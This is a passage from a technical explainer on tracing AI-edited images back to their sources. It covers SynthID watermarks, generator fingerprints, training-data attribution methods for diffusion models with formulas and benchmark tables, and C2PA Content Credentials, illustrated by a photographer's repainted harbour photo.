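SynthID is the most widely used watermark with a published description. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had put it on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. An encoder adds the watermark by changing the pixels of the finished image, so the same watermark works with all of Google's current and future image models.

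In SynthID, detecting whether an image contains a watermark is a separate task from reading the watermark's message. The message, or payload, can distinguish between models or between companies that use the service. SynthID-O, a version available to Google's partners, can store 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image.

To decide whether a score is high enough, the detector compares it with scores from a stored set of unmarked pictures:

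p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (1 + number of unmarked pictures)

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the suspect picture, p is 5 / 10,000, or 0.05%. The detector makes a similar calculation with marked pictures and can return no verdict when the two results are inconclusive. This avoids the coin-toss assumption, but the stored pictures have to resemble the ones the detector will be used on.

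Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of change, including crops, filters, noise and added text. It detected 99.98% of watermarks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 99.72% when every change was at its strongest. The next best method, WAM, detected 90.62% and 83.37% under the same conditions. On average, 99.59% of the bits in SynthID-O's 136-bit payload were correct. If errors were independent, the whole payload would be correct only about 57% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in a few badly damaged pictures, which would leave more payloads intact. A designer could also use some of the bits to correct errors in the rest.

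None of the 30 changes was regeneration by a diffusion model. Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID robust to weak regeneration models, such as simple autoencoders, but their detection results don't include these models. The 99.98% result is therefore strong evidence that the watermark survives everyday handling, but almost no evidence about whether it survives img2img or an instruction-based editor.

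Someone could also copy a watermark from one picture to another to give the second a false origin. To prevent this, SynthID's encoder makes the pattern depend on the picture's content, so a pattern taken from a picture of a harbour should not work on a portrait. Gowal and colleagues also describe storing embeddings of generated images and requiring a match with one of them as well as a valid watermark. Watermarks are more likely to miss a true match, while embedding searches are more likely to report a false one.

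A SynthID reading of the stormy painting would point to Google's software but not to a source photograph. The photographer might not get a clear reading, as The Intercept found with the White House picture.

### Traces that generators leave by themselves

Even without a watermark, a generator leaves statistical traces in its outputs, known as a model fingerprint. (Gowal and colleagues use "fingerprinting" differently, to refer to their stored embeddings.) A small classifier could tell OriPID's seven generators apart by these traces.

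Autoregressive image generators offer an unusually clear example, which Zhao, Kerner and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation*. These models build a picture from a fixed list of entries called a codebook, much as a language model builds a sentence from a fixed vocabulary. Each entry is a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns the chosen entries into pixels. To test a picture, a program approximately reverses the decoder and measures how far the recovered numbers, f, are from the nearest codebook entries, Q(f):

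QuantLoss = ‖f − Q(f)‖

For example, a model's codebook might have only two entries, (1, 2) and (4, 0). If part of a suspect picture gives (0.98, 2.03), it is 0.04 away from the first entry, which suggests that the model made the picture. Part of a camera photograph might give (2.2, 1.4), which is 1.34 away from the nearest entry, because the photograph wasn't made from the codebook's entries.

The method combines this distance with a second test, which encodes and decodes the picture again and measures how much it changes. Together they identified close to 100% of pictures from six generators, with a 1% false-positive rate. The method works even on pictures published long before anyone thought of checking them. However, the examiner needs the model's encoder, decoder and codebook, which the companies behind closed commercial editors don't normally provide.

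In *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, Ha, Ding and colleagues trace models instead of pictures. They send detailed prompts to a model, extract visual features from its outputs and compare the distribution of those features with that of known models. The results show whether someone fine-tuned the model from an existing one, and which one. This could help a company whose model someone has copied, but it requires access to the suspect model and cannot identify the origin of an individual picture.

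A model fingerprint identifies the generator, not the source photograph. Regeneration replaces earlier traces with new ones because the last model's decoder produces every pixel. If someone generates an image with one model and sharpens it by passing it through another, an examiner will mostly find traces of the second, as often happened with the repeatedly edited faces in *Modelship Attribution*.

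These traces can also fade without further AI editing. *Seeing the Edit* tests TruFor, a program that looks for signs of manipulation, after further training on AI-edited images. The test measures the area under the ROC curve, which is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing. TruFor scored 99.1% on the original files and 95.9% after fairly heavy JPEG compression, but 72.6% after the larger of two size reductions. Websites routinely shrink pictures, so the copy the photographer finds may already have lost much of this evidence.

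A model fingerprint can still help her indirectly, because EditTrack makes far fewer false links when the editors involved are known. If a fingerprint or a SynthID reading shows which company's editor made the painting, she can repeat the edit with the right software, as long as the company still offers it.

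## Training-data attribution in text-to-image models

A model fingerprint can point to the generator that made the stormy painting. Training-data attribution estimates which of the generator's training pictures most influenced the painting. Researchers want these estimates partly so that companies could pay the people whose pictures were used to train the model.

### Influence as a counterfactual

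A training picture can resemble an output without having affected it, because the model might have made the same output without that picture. Researchers therefore define influence by what would have changed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, write the influence of training picture i on an output x as

Δᵢ(x) = V(x; θ₋ᵢ) − V(x; θ)

Here θ is the weights of a model trained on the whole collection, and θ₋ᵢ is the weights of a model trained from scratch on everything except picture i. V measures how the model handles x. It is usually the loss, which is the model's average error when it estimates the noise added to x. If the loss is 0.10 for the full model and 0.13 for the model trained without picture i, Δᵢ is 0.03, and the model represents x less well without that picture.

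Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built D-Rep and OriPID, also compare the generated pictures themselves in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*. They call a set of training pictures influential if a model retrained without the set can no longer produce the same output. The comparison works because separately trained diffusion models turn the same starting noise into nearly the same picture, a property called seed consistency. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, removed a random 40% of the training data, retrained the model and still got strikingly similar pictures. So if removing a few hundred chosen pictures changes the output a lot, those pictures probably did influence it. The experiment also suggests that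 most training pictures have almost no influence of their own on any particular output.

Nobody can apply the definition directly to a large model. Wang and colleagues used MSCOCO, which has 118,287 captioned photographs, and measuring the influence of each one would have meant training 118,287 models. Finding the most influential set of 500 by trial would have meant testing every possible set, and the number of those has 1,402 digits. Stable Diffusion was trained on more than two billion pictures, and each retraining would take about as much computation as the original training. Removing one picture among billions would probably also change the model less than the ordinary variation between two training runs. The methods that follow are therefore all approximations.

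### Similarity search

The simplest approximation is to embed the output and every training picture, then rank the training pictures by similarity, as researchers did with SSCD to look for memorised pictures. A search takes milliseconds and doesn't require the model. But the ranking would be the same for a model that had never seen those pictures, so it reflects influence only to the extent that influence correlates with resemblance.

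### Gradients: TRAK and D-TRAK

A gradient lists, for each weight in the network, how the loss on a picture would change if that weight went up slightly. Training on a picture moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that picture. If an output and a training picture have similar gradients, training on the picture also lowered the loss on the output.

The basic score is the dot product of the two gradients, g(x) · g(xᵢ). Influence functions, an older idea from statistics, add a correction:

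I = g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(xᵢ)

The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves as the weights change. Suppose a network has only two weights, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the output, (1, 0) for picture A and (0, 1) for picture B. The dot product with the output's gradient is 2 for A and 1 for B. If the training loss curves four times as sharply for the first weight as for the second, H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and dividing by these values changes the scores to 0.5 for A and 1 for B. A's score falls because removing A would hardly move the first weight, since even a small change in that weight would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training set.

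H has a row and a column for every weight. One small model used by Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, has 35.7 million weights, so its H would have about 1.3 quadrillion entries. *TRAK* (2023) avoids this by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix P, which turns it into a much shorter list φ. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, give the resulting score as

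τ = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φ(xᵢ)

where Φ is a table with one shortened gradient per training picture, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) examines the errors introduced by TRAK's approximations. Treating the network as linear in its weights adds a substantial error, but the scores still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too much can make even that separation unreliable. The proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, whereas the small research models in most attribution tests have far more weights than examples.

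*Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced D-TRAK, which adapts TRAK to diffusion models. D-TRAK takes the gradient of the squared size of the network's output instead of the gradient of the loss. This works much better, though by the paper's own account there is no satisfactory explanation why. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) targets the change in the model's predictions, which is more principled because a change in the loss doesn't always mean a change in the output.

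### Unlearning the output

Wang and colleagues start from the output instead. They adjust the model so that it can no longer represent the generated picture, then check which training pictures it now represents badly. The adjustment minimises

−L(x, θ) + (N/2)(θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀)

L is the loss, θ₀ the original weights and N the number of training pictures. F, the Fisher information matrix, estimates how strongly the loss on the training set depends on each weight. The first term pushes up the loss on the output, and the second penalises changes to weights that the rest of the training set needs. The score of a training picture z is then

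τ = L(z, new weights) − L(z, θ₀)

If unlearning the stormy painting raises the loss on a seascape from 0.10 to 0.14 and leaves the loss on a cat at 0.12, the seascape scores 0.04 and the cat scores 0.

The method measures how removing the painting affects the seascape, which is the reverse of the effect in the definition. Serrà and colleagues point out that this reversed measurement doesn't establish that the seascape caused anything, although earlier experiments found that the two effects are significantly correlated.

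The method needs only one round of unlearning per output, but it must then compute the loss on every training picture several times. With MSCOCO, this takes 2.28 hours per output on one graphics processor. At the same speed, two billion training pictures would take more than four years per output.

### Fast Data Attribution

In November 2025, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, presented a way to move nearly all of this work to a single preparation stage. They trained a network to imitate the rankings that unlearning produces:

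1. Generate 5,000 pictures with the MSCOCO model.
2. For each one, use an ordinary image embedding to pick the 10,000 most similar training photographs.
3. Rank those 10,000 with an improved version of the unlearning method.
4. Train a small network on top of existing embeddings so that the cosine similarity between two pictures predicts the rank.

The embeddings come from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and from CLIP's text encoder, which processes the caption. For a photograph ranked k-th of 10,000, the target is π = k / 10,000, so the most influential photograph has the lowest target. The network's prediction is σ = 1 / (1 + e^−(αr + β)), where r is the cosine similarity and α and β are learned numbers. Training reduces

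ℓ = −π · log σ − (1 − π) · log(1 − σ)

which is smallest when σ equals π. One training example in ten is a photograph from outside the 10,000, with the worst possible rank as its target. Without these examples, the network was worse at recognising photographs that had nothing to do with the output.

Finding the influential photographs for a new output then becomes an ordinary embedding search, which takes 18.7 milliseconds, compared with 46.7 seconds for D-TRAK and 2.28 hours for unlearning. The model takes 21.5 seconds to generate a picture. Wang and colleagues note that image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, so a method that takes hours could cost far more than the service earns from the picture.

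They also applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using outputs from real users' prompts and candidates from LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web pictures. Because retraining the model was not feasible, they tested only whether the fast search agreed with the slow unlearning method it was trained to imitate, on 100,000 preselected candidates per output. This does not show whether the unlearning method is accurate for a model of that size, and an influential picture outside the 100,000 could not appear in the results.

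For Stable Diffusion, image embeddings alone predicted the teacher's rankings poorly, and good predictions required the captions. The teacher's unlearning scores may therefore reflect similar captions more than similar appearance. The fast method also learns only the order of the training pictures, so it can't distinguish an output that depends heavily on one photograph from an output that depends slightly on thousands.

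### Testing by retraining

The most direct test of an attribution method is to remove the training images it ranks as most influential, retrain the model from scratch and see whether it can still reproduce the output as well. Wang and colleagues did this for 110 pictures generated by a model trained on MSCOCO, removing the top 500, 1,000 or 4,000 photographs for each, so testing each method required 330 retrained models.

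The table shows how much the loss on the output rose, in thousandths, and the mean squared pixel difference between the regenerated picture and the original, in hundredths. Higher is better in the last three columns.

| Method | Time per output | Loss increase, 500 removed | Loss increase, 4,000 removed | Pixel difference, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | – | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
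| CLIP similarity | 10 ms | 4.2 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| DINO similarity | 12 ms | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| TRAK | 3.8 min | 5.2 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| D-TRAK | 47 s | 5.4 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Unlearning | 2.3 h | 5.6 | 9.8 | 6.1 |
| Unlearning, improved | 2.3 h | 5.8 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Fast Data Attribution | 19 ms | 5.3 | 9.4 | 6.3 |

Removing photographs at random also raises the loss, probably because the original model fits its own output better than any retrained model does. Methods are therefore best compared by their gap above the random baseline of 3.5. With 4,000 photographs removed, plain DINO similarity achieves about 64% of the improved unlearning method's gap, although it does not use the model. Fast Data Attribution closes roughly half of the remaining difference.

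The ranking of the methods depends on the measure. D-TRAK changes the regenerated picture more than either version of unlearning does, but unlearning raises the loss more. When Wang and colleagues left out the penalty that protects the rest of the training set, their method did no better than removing images at random.

Even 500 photographs, or 0.42% of the collection, is a large group. The test can show that a method identifies an influential group of photographs, but not that its top-ranked photograph was the most influential. The method scores each photograph separately, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that groups may interact in ways such scores miss. The two tourists' photographs from the quay would be an example. If both were in the training set, removing either one might change almost nothing, because the model would still learn the boat from the other. Removing both could change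 much more.

### The linear datamodeling score

A widely used alternative, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), tests whether attribution scores predict how well models trained on random parts of the data will perform. Zhao and colleagues drew 64 random halves of each training set and trained three models on each half to average out the randomness of training. For each half, they added up the attribution scores of its images. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the measured losses, which depends only on their order.

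Suppose a training set has four pictures, and a method scores how much each one helps the model represent an output. A gets 5, B gets 3, C gets 1 and D gets 0. The table shows what happens with four of the possible halves of the set.

| Half | Sum of scores | Predicted order | Measured loss | Actual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| A, C | 6 | 2 | 0.14 | 3 |
| B, D | 3 | 3 | 0.12 | 2 |
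| C, D | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a half's positions in the two orders and n is the number of halves. Here it is 1 − 6 · 2 / (4 · 15) = 0.8, so the LDS is 80%.

Real scores are much lower. Zhao and colleagues report these averages, in percent, for pictures generated by three small models. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, CIFAR-2 contains 5,000 of those pictures, and CelebA contains celebrity faces.

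| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 4.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| TRAK | 5.8 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| D-TRAK | 18.8 | 11.1 | 16.8 |
| Nonparametric attribution | 15.9 | 7.4 | 13.9 |

Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since models trained on two random halves of a training set are similar and their losses differ little. The LDS also assumes that the influences of individual training images add together. Wang and colleagues rejected the LDS for their own tests because that assumption doesn't hold for similarity search or unlearning.

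### Models customised on a few known photographs

A third kind of test creates outputs whose source is known. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) used Custom Diffusion to fine-tune more than 18,000 copies of Stable Diffusion on extra pictures, which took about six minutes per model. For 6,930 of them, the extra data was a single photograph of an object, such as a cat. The rest each learned an artistic style from about seven pictures.

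The tuned models then generated more than four million pictures from prompts such as "a watercolor painting of V* cat", where V* is a made-up word that training had linked to the photographed cat. The test is to find the tuning picture among a million web pictures, and recall at 10 is the share of tuning pictures that appear in the first ten results.

Existing embeddings found between 19% and 55% of the tuning pictures for objects and between 17% and 23% for styles, while a random guess would find about one in 100,000. DINO and CLIP did much better than SSCD, whereas in OriPID's results SSCD did better than CLIP and DINOv2. DINO and CLIP probably did better here because a customised model can draw the same subject in any pose or place, which favours networks that recognise subjects. A search that relies on layout, like OriPID's, would probably do badly.

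Training a linear map on top of the embeddings improved the results, including for object categories and art collections that were not in the training data. Prompts that changed the medium remained harder. For a charcoal drawing of a bird, both charcoal drawings and photographs of birds are reasonable answers.

The benchmark's correct answers are uncertain because the billions of pictures from the original training also affect the output. Wang and colleagues argue that tuning a model on extra pictures guarantees that those pictures have more influence. To test whether results carry over to ordinary training, they tuned models on sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 unrelated MSCOCO photographs. Scores on the benchmark matched scores on these models fairly well for up to 100 photographs, but less well for 1,000.

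In 2024 the team tested unlearning on 400 outputs from 20 of the customised models, with 100,000 web pictures as distractors. Unlearning traced objects about as well as specially trained embeddings did, and artistic styles significantly better. It also beat D-TRAK, which had come close to it on the smaller MSCOCO model. This suggests the approximations behind gradient scores get worse as models grow.

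Li and colleagues used a similar design to separate the sources of different parts of a picture. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 600 pictures covering ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds, then generated images that combined them, so the sources of each image's subject, style and background were known. The gradients that best identified each type of source came from different parts of the network. Their method learns how much weight to give each part, starting from the rankings of an existing method. *TrueMuse* (2026) applies the known-source design to music generators, because attributions are hard to check without a known set of sources.

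### Working without the model or its training set

Companies rarely release their models' weights, so outsiders can't compute gradients or unlearn anything. Zhao and colleagues' nonparametric method needs only the training pictures. It uses a mathematical fact about diffusion models. For a finite training set, a formula gives the best possible noise estimate, which is a weighted average over the training pictures. A model that followed this formula exactly would only reproduce its training set, so Zhao and colleagues use a version from recent theory that works on small patches. The weight of a training patch u for a noisy patch x_t of the output is

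w(u) = exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t · u‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ_t))) / (the same expression summed over all training patches)

Suppose there are only two training patches, with squared distances of 2 and 6. If 1 − ᾱ_t is 0.5, the closer patch gets 98% of the weight. If 1 − ᾱ_t is 0.9 and the distances stay the same, it gets 90%, because heavier noise makes the patches harder to tell apart. The method adds up each training picture's 100 highest weights for every location in the output, then averages over several noise levels. Because it scores patches, it can also show which part of a training picture matched.

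The method's linear datamodeling score (LDS) is far above CLIP's and not far below D-TRAK's. In a retraining test on 60 outputs, removing the method's top 1,000 training pictures changed the regenerated pictures slightly more than removing D-TRAK's top 1,000 when measured by pixel distance, and slightly less when measured by CLIP similarity. For CIFAR-2, however, 1,000 pictures is a fifth of the training set.

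The method never uses the model, so it gives the same answer for every model trained on the same pictures. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a principled guess about how the training data might have influenced an output, and they found that its scores remained reliable across several architectures.

In *FrED*, Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues (2026) add facts about the pictures, such as an artist's movement, teachers and collaborators, collected from WikiArt, Wikipedia and DBpedia. They raise a painting's similarity score when its facts fit the output well. On paintings in ten styles, this beat other methods that work without the model and closed much of the gap to gradient methods. But the generator was not trained on who taught whom, so a higher score from such facts is evidence of influence only when the facts go together with something visible.

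Man, Wei and Chen, in *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy*, propose a test for an examiner who has the model but not its training set. The examiner takes a suspect image, such as a photograph of an actress, and collects similar images from the internet. The examiner then trains one copy of the model on these images and trains another to unlearn them. If the outputs of the two copies move far apart, the original model had probably learned the subject. On four models, the test distinguished subjects the model had learned from those it had not with an area under the ROC curve above 80%. Because the test uses a group of similar images, a positive result shows that the model learned about the actress, but not that it learned from a particular photograph of her.

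### Methods from 2026

Serrà and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that existing attribution methods were too unreliable for real use, and they changed the unlearning method in several ways. Their model keeps training on the ordinary data while it unlearns the output, and it stops when it does about as badly on the output as an untrained network. They also measure the loss before and after with exactly the same noise, since the loss varies a lot with the noise, and replace the plain difference with

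(L₂ − L₁) / (|L₂| + |L₁|)

where L₁ is the loss before unlearning and L₂ the loss after. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 then scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09.

Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) returned to gradient-based attribution in September with *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*. Their method, TID, estimates how much removing a training picture would change the model's predictions for noisy versions of the output, without randomly shortening gradients as TRAK does. A second method, TIDE, learns to imitate TID's rankings from the generator's internal activations and returns results in milliseconds. Unlike Fast Data Attribution, it doesn't need a separate image encoder.

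To compare the methods, they removed the 2% of training pictures that each method ranked highest for each output, doing this for a whole set of outputs at once, and retrained. The table gives the probability that a picture regenerated after this removal differs more from its original than one regenerated after a random removal of the same size. A method no better than random removal would score 0.5. MUCS is Serrà and colleagues' method, and DAS is from *Diffusion Attribution Score*.

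| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| DINO similarity | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| D-TRAK | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DAS | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| MUCS | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TID | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| TIDE | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The gains are large on the first two datasets but small on MSCOCO, the only one with captions and so the closest to a commercial text-to-image model. On MSCOCO, only TID beats plain DINO similarity by more than 0.02, and the standard errors are about 0.02 to 0.03. Removing the pictures identified for many outputs at once also means that one output may have changed because of pictures identified for another output.

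Zhang and colleagues' method, CADT, appeared in October and traces each feature of a generated image separately. It runs the model twice on the same noisy picture, once with the full description and once with a single feature changed, and records how the internal activations differ at each stage of denoising. In one experiment, they trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it draw red triangles, which it had never seen. The blue triangles are the correct sources for the shape, and the red circles for the colour. Of CADT's top ten choices, 92% were correct for shape and 94% for colour. For shape, the figures were 34% for TRAK and 37% for DAS, close to what guessing would give if the three groups were equally large.

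### A photograph outside the training set

When someone uploads the photographer's boat picture to turn it into a painting, the model has already finished training. If the photograph was not in the training set, training without it gives the same model, so θ₋ᵢ equals θ and the photograph's influence Δᵢ is exactly zero. A perfect attribution method would correctly assign it no influence, even though the painting's whole composition came from it.

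An examiner could add the photograph to the list of candidates anyway. Similarity search, Fast Data Attribution and the nonparametric method would probably all give it a high score because it looks like the painting. But the score would then measure similarity rather than estimate influence on training, with the same risk as an ordinary similarity search of ranking the other tourist's photograph first. OriPID's method was designed for this kind of search and tested on it.

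Even if the photograph was in the training set, attribution could mislead, because a famous picture may influence outputs that nobody made by editing it. A high score therefore wouldn't show that anyone uploaded the photograph. For an edited picture, the relevant question is what the model would have produced from a different input, which is closer to what EditTrack measures. The attribution tests used pictures generated from noise, with at most a label or a caption, so they provide little evidence about edited photographs.

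Access is another obstacle for someone who has only the painting and her own files.

| Method | Needs the training pictures | Needs the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search, nonparametric attribution, FrED | Yes | No |
| TRAK, D-TRAK, DAS, unlearning, MUCS, TID | Yes | Yes |
| Fast Data Attribution | Yes | To prepare the search |
| Man and colleagues' test | No | Yes |

In most cases, only the company that trained the model could run the attribution. Concept watermarks such as ProMark and TokenTrace partly avoid this restriction by recording the source in advance.

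Attribution fits the photographer's problem much better if someone fine-tuned a model on her pictures. A person could customise Stable Diffusion on ten of her harbour photographs and generate any number of new harbour images that look like hers. Those ten photographs would then have an unusually large influence on the output, and they would be the only candidates for attribution.

With so few photographs in the tuning set, an examiner who had them and the base model could measure each one's influence directly by repeating the tuning without it. At six minutes per model, this would take about an hour. Repeating the process with several random seeds would show how much of each difference was due to chance. If two of the photographs showed the same boat, the examiner would also have to leave out both at once.

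The difficulty is that the photographer would normally not have the tuning set. Without it, she could search her own archive with embeddings like those in the customised-model benchmark. Before any extra training, the best of them put the right photograph in the first ten results only about half the time in a search of a million pictures. An archive of a few thousand would be easier to search, but it would contain many photographs of the same harbour. Even a good match would not show whether someone had tuned a model on the photograph or uploaded it for editing. Liu and colleagues warn, in discussing payment and copyright claims, that "attribution scores alone do not establish copying".

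## Recording the source when the image is made

All the methods so far try to identify a picture's source after someone has made the picture. The editing program has the source photograph open while it makes the new picture, so it could record which file it used and attach that record to the result.

The main standard for such records is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA's steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and the BBC, according to a guide for publishers by the news-industry standards body IPTC (2026).

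### What a manifest contains

A Content Credential is a block of data, called a manifest, that a camera or program usually stores inside the image file. C2PA (2025) describes three parts of a manifest. Assertions are statements about the picture, such as "created" or "edited". The claim ties them together, and the claim signature is a digital signature on the claim.

The camera or program computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it against a public certificate, much as a browser checks a secure website. If someone later changes an assertion or the claim, the check fails.

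Every manifest must also contain a hard binding, which is a cryptographic hash of all or part of the file. Unlike a perceptual hash, it changes completely if a single pixel changes, so a valid manifest matches only one exact file.

A valid signature shows who signed the assertions and that they are unaltered, but not that they are true. Since version 2.0 of the standard (January 2024), C2PA's own list of trusted signers has covered devices and programs, not people. A photographer or publisher can add a name with a separate certificate.

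### How the source photograph gets into the record

C2PA calls the files that went into a picture its ingredients, and it distinguishes three relationships.

| Relationship | What the ingredient is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| parentOf | The picture that the tool opened and changed | The red boat photograph, before the storm |
| componentOf | Something placed inside the new picture | A warship pasted into the harbour |
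| inputTo | Something fed to a model | A prompt or a style reference |

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how a tool should record an AI edit. The new manifest begins with an "opened" action that points to the photograph as the parent. Further actions record the type of edit, the time, the software and a code for generative AI. If the photograph has its own manifest, the new manifest links to it by hash.

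This would solve the problem of the two tourists, because the manifest of the photographer's picture contains a hash of her file, and the other tourist's picture has a different hash even if the two look alike. The parent entry also records which picture came first, which reporters couldn't learn by comparing the two versions of the White House arrest photograph.

The record is weaker if the photograph had no credentials. C2PA's sample entry for such an ingredient has a title, a file format, a date and a description, none of which identifies a particular file. A validator, the software that checks manifests, marks the ingredient's provenance as unknown and continues. Unless the tool also stores a copy or a hash of the photograph, the record shows only that a source was used.

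Tools may also record the same upload differently. C2PA treats a photograph that someone modifies as a parent, but a "seed image" for a generator as an input. Img2img at high strength fits both descriptions, so an examiner who looked only at parents could miss the source.

A tool can also save the prompt, random seed, guidance scale and number of denoising steps as inputs. An examiner with access to the same editor could then repeat the edit with its original settings instead of inferring an instruction from captions, which would remove most of the guesswork from a test like EditTrack's.

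### When the metadata disappear

Metadata are easy to lose. Adobe Research (2026) says that many platforms remove them during upload, and IPTC describes C2PA metadata as "removable by design" because many legitimate tools discard metadata. LinkedIn shows an icon on pictures with valid credentials, but the displayed copy lacks the manifest, so a user who saves that copy can't check the credentials independently.

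Even a site that kept the manifest would break the hard binding by resizing the picture, unless it signed a new manifest for the resized version. Singhi and colleagues, who built DinoHash, conclude from this that C2PA does not work in practice.

C2PA's answer is a durable credential. The signer stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository, and a soft binding leads back to it. C2PA's specification allows two kinds:

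- An invisible watermark holds an identifier. A program reads it from the picture and asks the repository for the matching manifest.
- A fingerprint is something computed from the picture itself, such as a perceptual hash. The repository looks for a stored fingerprint that is close to it.

Fingerprint matching is approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person review any credential found this way. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail of the original for comparison.

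Regeneration undermines both watermarks and fingerprints. It tends to erase faint watermarks such as TrustMark, Adobe's open watermark. IPTC says TrustMark protects only against accidental removal, because anyone can study the published method and reverse it. Fingerprints find near-duplicates, and a harbour scene repainted as a storm may differ too much from the original to match.

A successful lookup can mislead too. If the old watermark survives regeneration, it leads to the manifest of the earlier picture, which doesn't describe the new one. That helps someone looking for the source, but a website that displayed the recovered credential without explanation would attach a signed history to a picture the signer never saw.

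### One photograph through three tools

Suppose the photographer takes her boat picture with a camera that signs its files. A client changes the sky in an editor that supports Content Credentials, adds a watermark and stores the manifest in a repository. The client posts the result on a site that strips metadata. A stranger then downloads it and turns it into an oil painting with an img2img program that doesn't support the standard.

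| Step | Manifest in the file | Recovery | What an examiner can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Manifest A, with a hash of the photograph | Not needed | The file is unchanged since the camera signed it |
| Edit in a supporting tool | Manifest B, which lists the photograph as parent | Not needed | The exact source file and the tool |
| Post on a site that strips metadata | None | The watermark probably leads to B | The same, if the recovered manifest is the right one |
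| Regeneration in an unsupported tool | None | The watermark probably fails, and a fingerprint may suggest B | A likeness to the edited picture, and a signed link from there to the photograph |

After the edit, the evidence is about as strong as possible, because manifest B links to manifest A, which contains the hash of her file. C2PA's implementation guidance describes the same arrangement for a newspaper that crops a picture from a credentialed camera.

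After the upload, tracing the copy depends on the repository. A good watermark should survive if the copy has only been shrunk and recompressed, as SynthID-O did in Google's tests of everyday changes. If the client's editor hadn't added a watermark or stored a fingerprint, the client's original file would still contain the manifest, but nobody could find it from the copy on the website.

No record covers the regeneration, so the examiner has to find the edited picture with one of the search methods and judge whether the painting came from it. This is easier than tracing the painting directly to the original photograph, because the edited picture was the stranger's actual input. The signed record then links the edited picture to the original photograph.

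The chain can also restart if the stranger opens the painting in an editor that supports C2PA and saves it. The file then gets a new, valid manifest whose parent has no known history. C2PA accepts this and says that people can still trust such a file based on its latest signer. A valid credential may therefore lack the full history needed for tracing.

### Who attaches credentials now

IPTC's guide, last updated in July 2026, lists these products among those available to the public:

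| Group | Products |
|---|---|
| Cameras | High-end Leica and Nikon models, the Canon EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, and several Sony models |
| Phones | Google Pixel, and Samsung's Galaxy S25 for pictures edited with AI |
| Editors | Adobe Photoshop, Lightroom and Premiere |
| Image generators | OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft |
| Platforms that read credentials | LinkedIn and TikTok |

The Leica and Nikon cameras use older versions of the standard, and Canon offers its system specifically to news organisations. Google adds a SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata to pictures made with Gemini, and OpenAI has announced it will do the same. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July (C2PA, 2026).

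In February, C2PA (2026) said that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard. But IPTC counts a little over 400 members of C2PA itself, and Adobe Research gives "over 6,000" as the membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a related group that promotes the standard. C2PA's figure may therefore count people and organisations that have joined, many of which may not have a working product.

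IPTC's list also doesn't show which generators name an uploaded photograph as an ingredient. Adobe's *C2PA metadata in AI Assistant* says one of the company's marketing tools always attaches metadata to generated pictures, including those made from a reference image. That metadata could be only a label marking the picture as AI-generated, which wouldn't help the photographer trace it back to the original photograph.

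### Marking training pictures: EKILA, ProMark and TokenTrace

Adobe's researchers have worked on a related record for training data. *EKILA* (Balan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) matches generated pictures to training pictures by visual similarity and combines the result with C2PA records and tokens that represent rights, so that artists could be credited and receive royalties. Similarity alone doesn't show that a training picture influenced the generated one.

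Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues (2024), in *ProMark*, marked the training pictures instead:

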